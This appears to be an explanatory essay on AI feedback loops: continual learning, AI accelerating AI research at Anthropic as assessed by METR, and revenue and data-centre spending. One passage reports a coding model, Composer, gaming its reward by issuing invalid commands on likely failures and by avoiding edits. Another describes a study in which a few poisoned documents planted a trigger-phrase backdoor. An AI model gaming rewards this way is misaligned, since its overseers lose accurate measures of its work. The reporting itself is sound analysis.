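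Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, based on the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backpropagation. But the main published evidence for that algorithm, from 2024, concerns a different fault, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new, and does not establish that a network will retain its old skills. In one image-recognition test, an ordinary network reached 89 per cent accuracy on an early task but only 77 per cent on its 2,000th. Continual backpropagation avoids this decline by regularly resetting a few little-used units.

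### Unreliable feedback

Even if a model forgets nothing, it may learn the wrong lesson. A user who writes "keep it short" may mean this email or every email, or may just be busy that day. Some messages give no reliable basis for a lasting change. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) tries to identify the conditions under which each lesson applies, so that the model's behaviour changes only under those conditions.

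Composer learned to exploit mistakes in its reward system. Cursor originally discarded any attempt in which the model issued an invalid tool command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which protected it from a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking more clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Staff noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to detect with real users than in a simulation, but in both cases people had to find and fix the fault.

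Some users may also try to corrupt the model deliberately. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel asks how developers will stop users from planting hidden behaviour in a model that learns from everyone. A 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that a large volume of honest data offers little protection. In the experiment, 250 malicious documents in the pretraining data were enough to make models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The number needed was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights.

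### Testing and privacy

A company that releases a version every five hours could produce about 1,750 a year. Cursor runs automatic tests on each new version of Composer, which keeps the cost of testing down, but if an outside evaluator took a month to assess one version, about 144 newer ones could be released in that time. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single fixed model. Patel suggests monthly or quarterly inspections in place of one large check before release. These would catch slow changes, but a sudden fault could affect users for weeks.

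Privacy conflicts with shared learning because a model may memorise a passage from one customer's documents and repeat it to another. Keeping separate notes or weights for each customer prevents this, but then customers don't benefit from what the system learns from others. Customers can instead share one model trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can change the weights and adds random noise to the updates.

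Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a small language model released in 2025, and found no sign that the model had memorised its training text. But VaultGemma performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The method also works against one of the main benefits of learning during use, because it is designed to hide any lesson that appears in only one customer's data.

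### The dispute over experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI would come to improve mainly through its own experience, which would eventually far exceed the amount of human data used to train it. They thought developers were running out of useful human data in fields such as mathematics and programming, and that imitation could not take a system beyond what people already knew. One of their examples was AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving program, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more through its own attempts.

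AlphaProof learned from software that can check any proof and didn't need customers, so it supports learning from experience in general more than learning while in use. Sutton has since moved closer to the idea of learning while in use. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that never stop learning. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations as it acts.

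Patel's argument is about usefulness at work. In June 2025 he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He developed the point in a December essay, which Grilo (2026) reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist had told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for this. Patel answered that people are valuable because employers don't need to build a separate training process for every such task in every laboratory. He expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years.

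Others think longer context windows and better notes will be enough. If a new employee needs six months to become productive, a model might keep a record of six months' work in its context. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also considered many of the obstacles less serious than Patel did.

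One objection to relying on context is that it takes a lot of memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, needs 320 kilobytes to keep each token in its context. If an employee reads and hears 2,000 words an hour, 1,000 working hours come to about 2.7 million tokens. Keeping them in context would take roughly 850 gigabytes, six times as much as the model's weights. Newer designs compress this information, so the memory requirement is not a fixed limit. Quality can also decline in long contexts. Dario Amodei told Patel that this may happen when developers train a model on shorter texts than it later has to handle.

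Patel objects to notes because some skills are hard to put into words. He imagines a line of saxophone beginners, each of whom has one session and leaves written advice for the next. However long the line, no student will play well at the first attempt. Notes are much better suited to a refund policy or a list of known software faults. Much office work consists of such things, so stored notes could make AI considerably more useful, though this would not settle whether it can learn every skill a job requires.

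Patel's forecasts have changed quickly. In June 2026, he described a possible 2027 in which AI improved mainly through experience in use. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, mainly because AI would automate AI research. Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still said that missing learning abilities made current models less productive, but he no longer treated this as a reason to expect slow progress overall.

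### A thousand copies at a thousand customers

Suppose a developer gives each of a thousand customers a copy of the same model, and each copy learns something different. Some of what they learn is useful only locally, such as which manager approves refunds at a particular shop. If a copy learns a tenth of the remaining local rules each week, it will know 65 per cent of them after ten weeks and 90 per cent after 22, and will then improve very little unless the rules change. The developer gets a thousand separate improvements that level off in the same way. Merging them would add nothing, and could do harm if a copy applied one shop's refund policy at another.

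Other lessons are useful everywhere, such as how to avoid a fault in a popular accounting program. For these lessons, the number of copies matters a great deal. If one copy has probability p of encountering a situation in a given month, and copies encounter it independently, the probability that at least one of N copies does so that month is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

| How often one copy meets the situation | Chance in a month, one copy | 1,000 copies | 2,000 copies |
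|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 months | 10% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Once in 1,000 months | 0.1% | 63% | 86% |
| Once in 100,000 months | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

A single copy would take 83 years on average to encounter a situation that arises once in 1,000 months. With a thousand copies, one will probably encounter it in the first month, and merging can then transfer what that copy learned to all the others, more completely than any human worker can learn from colleagues.

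The same calculation shows when the gains from pooling level off. Another thousand copies add nothing to what the developer knows about common situations, but they double the chance of meeting very rare ones. Patel predicted in December 2025 that the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot on the job and the next thousand less, possibly following a power law. If the number of different lessons grows with the square root of the number of copies, for example, doubling the copies brings 41 per cent more lessons. As with the user-data loop, this compounds only if the extra lessons lead to at least twice as much use. The number of lessons could keep growing if customers give better agents new kinds of work, which may be why Patel predicted in August 2026 that the advantage of having the best model would accelerate.

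The developer still has to combine what the copies have learned. Averaging their weights works badly for rare lessons, because a weight change in only one copy out of a thousand shrinks to a thousandth of its size. Patel describes AI researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents could bring their experience back to a central model, which would train on all of it together. This could preserve a rare lesson if the training gave it enough emphasis and someone had checked that it was true.

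Running a thousand separate models is also inefficient. Computers run a model efficiently when they process many requests with the same weights at once, and Patel estimates that one large model needs more than 2,400. He thinks a single user with a personal set of weights might need over 100 times as much computing per request. Low-rank adapters reduce this problem because customers can share the main weights. A typical adapter adds 131,072 weights to a layer of about 16.8 million (4,096 × 4,096), an increase of less than 1 per cent.

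Patel accepts that merging many separately trained models may be harder than updating one, but he expects developers to manage it eventually. For now, Cursor avoids the difficulty by training one model on the same kind of signal from all its users, while Trajectory adapts models to individual customers.

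## AI used to develop AI

In the research loop, a model helps develop its successor, for example by writing the code for an experiment or finding a fault in a training run. This loop does not depend on what customers type or correct. An advanced form of it is usually called recursive self-improvement, although each model improves a later one rather than itself.

### From a model's work to a better model

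In *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Anthropic divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the computing systems and oversee training. Researchers choose which experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next. An improvement to the training method might go through these steps:

1. A researcher or a model proposes a change, such as a different order for the training data.
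2. AI agents write the code for it and fix whatever fails.
3. The company trains small models with and without the change and compares them.
4. Researchers judge whether the difference is real and whether it will hold up in a much larger model.
5. The company combines the changes that pass and trains a full-size model, which can take months.
6. Staff use the new model in the next round, often before any customer sees it.

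Faster coding shortens only one part of an AI experiment. Suppose an experiment takes ten working days: four writing code, four waiting for the computers and two deciding what to do. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the experiment takes six and a half days, an overall speedup of about 1.5 times. Even if coding were instant, the experiment would take six days. A researcher can work on other projects while waiting, but those projects need computers too.

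Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews in which AI researchers imagined AI speeding up their field. Most of them named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. One said that there was already a backlog of experiments, so a lot of extra thinking would not speed up progress enormously. These were opinions about a hypothetical case. AI may ease the constraint, for instance by designing smaller experiments or stopping hopeless ones early.

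The need for human judgement also limits how much AI can speed up AI development. A program can test whether code runs, but researchers may learn that they chose a poor research direction only after months of mediocre results. Training data can also run short, particularly for work whose quality no program can check, and developing algorithms faster does not by itself produce more data.

### What the companies reported

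Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that the company's programmers merged (accepted into its shared software) in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their risks, estimated what this meant for research (Kwa 2026). He assumed that code written in 2026 was as useful per line as code written before 2025, and no more verbose. On that assumption, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The estimate is his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with it. It also depends heavily on the assumption about code quality, because AI can write long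 programs where a person would have written short ones.

In September Anthropic published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the share doesn't measure how fast the research moves, because Claude could lead most projects while they all waited for the same computers.

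OpenAI said on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still directed the system and set the research priorities. By OpenAI's measurements, its agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives March 2028 as OpenAI's target for a more capable AI researcher.

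Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them, but people judge this poorly. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the summary of a trial that METR ran in early 2025. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. Afterwards, the programmers believed the tools had cut their working time by 20 per cent, but tasks with AI had taken 19 per cent longer. Coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' error is still a reason to distrust surveys. METR (2026) cited earlier research of this kind in May, when it judged that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence. METR also criticised the survey's sample size and how Anthropic had framed its questions.

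### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is a much better source of evidence. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, surveys and the company's spending on AI agents. They also held about 15 interviews with key staff.

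The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also based its overall judgement on evidence that is not in the public report. Most of the staff on the project thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the team.

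METR's figure is higher than the estimates Anthropic had published only weeks earlier. According to Mowshowitz, the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. The September view that Anthropic had not yet sustained a doubling is therefore out of date, although METR's confidence interval still includes both of Anthropic's earlier estimates.

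METR gave reasons its estimate might be wrong in either direction. AECI concentrates on tasks whose results can be checked, and AI may be improving more slowly at other work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look impressive by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, and gains on AECI had sometimes understated how much models had improved in practice.

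### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that the doubled pace was not a result of the company buying computers faster, because Anthropic's training compute had not been growing faster than before. If it were, the doubling would be little evidence about the research loop. Training compute was still growing, so part of the company's total progress still came from additional hardware.

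METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, meaning the increase in the pace of progress, not all progress. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports this figure. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1. Without that contribution the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

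Other causes probably mattered more at the start. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have set off the acceleration in late 2025, but did not think they could explain why it had lasted. Breakthroughs do sometimes cause large accelerations. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of progress and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

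Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains from AI. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree. The interviews suggested that AI was helping mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

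METR found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative and much of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent estimate. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

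Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. He also wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

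Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much", and describes critics' worry that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they give it access to their models. The redactions are a more serious problem than METR's possible lack of independence, because outsiders can examine the rise in the index but can't test most of the evidence about its cause.

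METR published a companion study on the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In August, Anthropic had said it did not believe its models had crossed a threshold in its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. METR also found that the public risk report understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

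To meet the threshold, Anthropic must see or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research must be a plausible cause. In the prospectus for its planned public share sale, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic said in an amended filing of 10 November that it had determined it met the threshold. It based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the expected course of research. The filing is evidence of what Anthropic expects,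 but it adds no new measurement of the loop.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Her calculation has several steps, each of which depends on an assumption. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the unredacted report.

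She first assumes that AI causes roughly the whole doubling. This is slightly generous, since METR attributed most of it to AI, but it changes the result less than the later assumptions do.

Cotra then treats capability as the product of training compute and gains in algorithmic efficiency, which Anthropic calls compute multipliers. Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total growth rate requires the contribution from algorithms to rise from 0.5 to 1.5 times the earlier total, a threefold increase. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. She gives 2.5 to 3 as a reasonable range and widens it to 2 to 3 because of the uncertainty. This step also assumes that a point on the index represents the same proportional gain in capability before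 and after October 2025.

The next assumption concerns how researchers and computers combine. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, and makes labour and experiment compute equally important:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, doubling the speed requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. Her estimate of 4 to 9 comes from these two multiples.

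The answer depends heavily on using equal weights. The table shows how much labour the same formula requires when labour has a different weight.

| Weight of labour | To double algorithmic progress | To triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 times the labour | 39 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 9 times |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 4.8 times |

The formula also assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of computers. If the speed of progress instead follows the harmonic mean of labour and experiment compute, the two are harder to substitute. Four times as much labour with the same compute would then make research only 1.6 times as fast, and even unlimited labour could at most double its speed. If METR is right about the doubling and its cause, either researchers can work around a shortage of computers fairly well or AI has reduced the compute that experiments need.

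Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so it needs ever more research labour to stay at the new pace. She thinks that after several months of faster progress, the necessary uplift may be about tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less. She compares this to each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because they would duplicate and interrupt one another's work.

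The agreement Cotra notes between her figure and the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported deserves little weight, because METR considers the staff polls very weak evidence and modest changes to Cotra's assumptions would move her figure well below 5 or above 30. Her calculation is more useful for showing that a very large gain in individual productivity can produce a much smaller gain in overall progress. On her formula, with compute and algorithms contributing equally at first, a twelvefold productivity gain makes algorithmic progress 3.5 times as fast and total progress 2.2 times as fast, even before new ideas become harder to find.

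### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that a one-point gain on the capability index raises research productivity by about 9 per cent, while a self-sustaining research loop would need an increase of about 15 per cent.

The figure of 15 comes from their estimate that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so one point corresponds to about 15 per cent more efficiency. If each 1 per cent gain makes the next require 1 per cent more research, research must become 15 per cent more productive with every point just to maintain the pace. At 9 per cent, the loop is about 60 per cent as strong as it would have to be.

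These percentages compound quickly. Over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, a gain of 9 per cent per point makes research about four times as productive, and a gain of 15 per cent makes it more than nine times as productive. A tenfold uplift would not by itself show that the loop had become strong enough, because if Anthropic's models took 27 points to reach it, the gain per point would still be 9 per cent. Cotra's tenfold figure also counts only researchers' labour, which would achieve less if compute for experiments were short.

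The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the loop is far weaker, about five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' scale, that would be roughly 1.5 to 3 per cent per point. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Benchmark tasks need clear rules for success and failure, whereas a company's own work is full of unclear goals and unexpected complications.

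Naam's evidence comes from data that OpenAI and Google have released on their internal use of AI. He looks at the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. On OpenAI's real tasks, the horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than well-known forecasts implied. Both companies' data pointed to much shorter horizons than the benchmarks did. Naam says he makes little use of Anthropic's data because the company has released less detail.

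This is a good argument against forecasting from benchmark horizons alone. It is a weaker argument against METR's finding, which concerns a different company and does not depend on AI working unsupervised for long. A researcher whose assistant reliably does one-hour tasks can still work much faster. But if AI is improving slowly at long, messy projects, people will still have to choose and check its work, which will limit how much further the uplift can grow.

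Cotra, by contrast, writes that if the acceleration compounds, METR's result "naively implies" extreme superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. A hypothetical example shows the effect of compounding. Suppose progress that would have taken two years at the old pace now takes 12 months, and each further step of the same size takes half as long as the one before. Four steps then take 22.5 months, and any number of steps takes less than 24. If the pace instead stays at double the old one, four steps take four years.

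The three readings differ largely because they begin from different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the size of each link in the loop, so an error in any link affects the result. Naam relies on evidence from ordinary work inside two companies. Cotra starts from the overall pace of progress at a third company, works backwards to the labour that could explain it, and then asks what happens if AI keeps increasing that labour. Her method captures any gains the others might miss, but it can also count gains that came from outside the loop. Her extrapolation holds only if the next improvement in the models adds enough labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of research, which her backward calculation does not establish. According to Mother Jones, Cotra wants "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

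### Losses along the way

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues for an intermediate view that he calls lossy self-improvement. He holds that models help build their successors but friction reduces each gain, so progress continues without runaway acceleration.

The gap between the staff's estimates and METR's finding fits this description. A twelvefold gain for individuals, if that figure is even close to right, became a roughly twofold gain for the company's models. Some of the gain is lost because experiments have to wait for computers, and some because algorithms are only one source of progress. People also have to review what AI agents produce, and a hundred agents can generate more ideas than a small team can judge.

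Still, a loop can sustain itself after losing most of each gain, as long as the rest outweighs the rising difficulty of research. Suppose each new model would make research 100 per cent faster in a company without friction, but friction removes three-quarters of that gain. Research still goes 25 per cent faster. Progress then accelerates if the next improvement takes 20 per cent more work, and slows down if it takes 30 per cent more. Lambert's argument therefore holds only if the losses are large compared with the rising difficulty of research, or grow as companies automate more of the work.

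Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues the opposite for a future in which AI does all the research. It compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. For example, if the number of researchers grew by 20 per cent a year and software efficiency by 40 per cent, the ratio would be 2, and over the long run each doubling of researchers would have accompanied a fourfold gain in efficiency.

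If software replaces the researchers, software that is four times as efficient can run four times as many AI researchers on the same chips. At a ratio of 2, meaning that each doubling of researchers doubles efficiency twice, they achieve a sixteenfold gain in efficiency, and the process speeds up. At a ratio of 0.5, each doubling of researchers raises efficiency by only 41 per cent, and the process slows down. In Jones's model, this ratio is λ/β, and the process speeds up if it exceeds 1. Forethought concludes that it probably does, so fully automated research could produce dramatically better AI within months, even on a fixed number of chips.

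The main weakness of this calculation is that companies' computing power grew along with their research teams. If part of the past improvement came from running more experiments, the ratio overstates the researchers' contribution. Running more AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips would also leave less computing time for their experiments. Forethought treats fixed computing power as one of two major obstacles to its conclusion.

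Forethought's conclusion is compatible with a present loop strength of 60 per cent, because Forethought describes AI that does all of the work, while Cunningham and colleagues describe AI that does only part of it. People limit the overall speed as long as they have to perform some essential step, and automating the last such step could strengthen the loop considerably. Amodei wrote at the end of November 2026 that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future.

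### A faster pace and a self-sustaining one

Even if AI caused all of Anthropic's acceleration, that would not show that the acceleration sustains itself. A single large gain in research labour can raise the growth rate for years before the effect fades. In the earlier example from Jones's model, research staff grow by 4 per cent a year and the technology by 8 per cent. If AI suddenly makes every researcher ten times as productive and then stops improving, the technology's growth jumps to 80 per cent a year. But ideas get harder to find as the technology advances, so growth is back to 8 per cent by the time the technology is 100 times better than it would have been without AI.

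A company can therefore stay at double the old pace only if AI's contribution keeps growing, and it can speed up further only if that growth more than offsets the increasing difficulty of the problems. METR compared two periods and found the second about twice as fast. This result is consistent with either a step up to a new, steady pace or the start of a continuing acceleration. There are too few models since October 2025 to tell which with much confidence.

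To be self-sustaining, acceleration also has to continue without growth in outside inputs, and Anthropic's training compute was still growing. METR found that this growth had not accelerated, so faster compute growth does not explain the faster pace. The finding does not show what the pace would have been with a fixed number of chips.

A company could investigate this more directly by giving some teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same staffing and computing budget, and comparing how much they improved a standard training method over several months. Repeating the comparison with each new model would show whether the advantage was growing fast enough to offset the rising difficulty. The test would slow research by the teams with the older model.

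Anthropic has since decided to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical account of Amodei's November essay. Safety research is exempt. Two weeks could be a noticeable delay for a company that finished three internal models between July and October, but outsiders cannot confirm that Anthropic follows the rule. The company also said it would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If the measured pace of AI progress falls in the following months, forecasters will have to separate the effect of these decisions from any weakening of the feedback loop in which models help develop better models.

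## Revenue, adoption and the wider economy

Faster research still needs chips, which cost money. In the revenue loop, customers pay for AI services, the developer spends the money on computing power, and the better models that result bring in more customers. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale sets out this plan. The company aims to reinvest its revenue in research, talent and computing infrastructure, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*.

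Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model, where spending on training compute grows in proportion to revenue. They again calculate its strength by multiplying the elasticities along it. Their estimates imply that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The revenue loop would therefore compound even without better algorithms if those 4.5 points at least doubled revenue.

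Anthropic's record appears to pass this test. The 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 implies about a twelvefold rise in revenue, and the company's quarterly revenue rose about thirtyfold between early 2025 and mid-2026. But new products and the many firms buying AI for the first time also contributed to that growth, and Anthropic presumably took some sales from rivals. A model that beats its competitors can add much more to one company's revenue than to the industry's.

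### What the companies earn

The published revenue figures are not equally reliable. American companies must have the annual accounts in a prospectus audited, but their interim figures are usually unaudited. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives Anthropic's accounts up to June 2026, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* adds the third quarter. OpenAI has not listed its shares, and its quarterly figure comes from an unnamed person quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*.

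| Company and period | Revenue | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Company's interim accounts |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | about $17 billion | Company's interim figures |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | Unnamed source |

In September, press reports put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a much lower figure, unchanged for two months. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes part of the difference to accounting. The lower figure works out to $12.5 billion a quarter, which is closer to the quarterly figure than the $17.5 billion implied by the higher one.

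Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from more than 140 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47 per cent in the third. The increase in dollars also shrank, from nearly $7 billion to a little over $5 billion. One quarter is too little to establish a trend, but it is a reason not to extrapolate the earlier rate.

Investors have paid for much more of Anthropic's expansion than customers have. By June 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion, while its revenue since the start of 2023 came to about $21 billion. In November it raised another $107.3 billion through a share sale and private placement. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI developers' budgets depend largely on what investors expect. Developers can therefore use a promising model to raise money for its successor before the model has earned much, so the loop can run faster than sales alone would allow.

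Investors' expectations can also reverse. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* describes a global fall in AI shares as investors began to doubt that data centres would pay for themselves quickly. By the time Anthropic listed, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11 per cent since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors still paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had planned to ask.

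Anthropic's sales appear to come closer to covering its costs than OpenAI's do. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge, mostly because notes convertible into shares had gained value. Its operating loss was $693 million, after it spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays a report, again from an unnamed source, that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. If that is right, OpenAI spent more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue.

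### Spending on data centres

Both developers rent much of their computing power from larger companies. Those companies' capital spending (on long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers) gives a better idea of the scale. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The companies forecast a total of $720–740 billion for the whole of 2026. Not all of this is for AI, and some of it serves the companies' own products.

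These companies have long paid for data centres out of profits from advertising, shopping and software, but that is becoming difficult. In the first nine months of 2026 they generated $498 billion in cash from their operations and invested $496.7 billion, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Fitzgerald's investment total for the same months is over $515 billion, probably because the definitions differ. Investment had grown by 93 per cent in a year and operating cash by 24 per cent. Google and Meta stopped buying back their own shares.

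Cash was even tighter in the third quarter. The combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon, which is the cash left after capital spending, fell to minus $45.2 billion from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The companies are borrowing to make up the difference. They and the software company Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. The same article cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027.

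### Why the loop weakens as it grows

Growth at this rate cannot last long. If the four companies' capital spending kept rising by 84 per cent a year, it would pass $28 trillion in 2032, nearly as much as the American economy now produces in a year. The economist Basil Halperin calls this "running out of GDP". Once AI investment takes up as large a share of the economy as people are willing to give it, it can grow only as fast as the economy does. Even then, cheaper chips would let each dollar buy more computing.

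A single company escapes this limit because it is small. It can double its sales by taking customers from rivals or drawing spending away from other industries, and it can buy twice as many chips without moving their price much. For the world as a whole, the loop compounds through training compute alone only if 4.5 more points on the capability index would double economic output. No effect measured so far comes close to that. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years.

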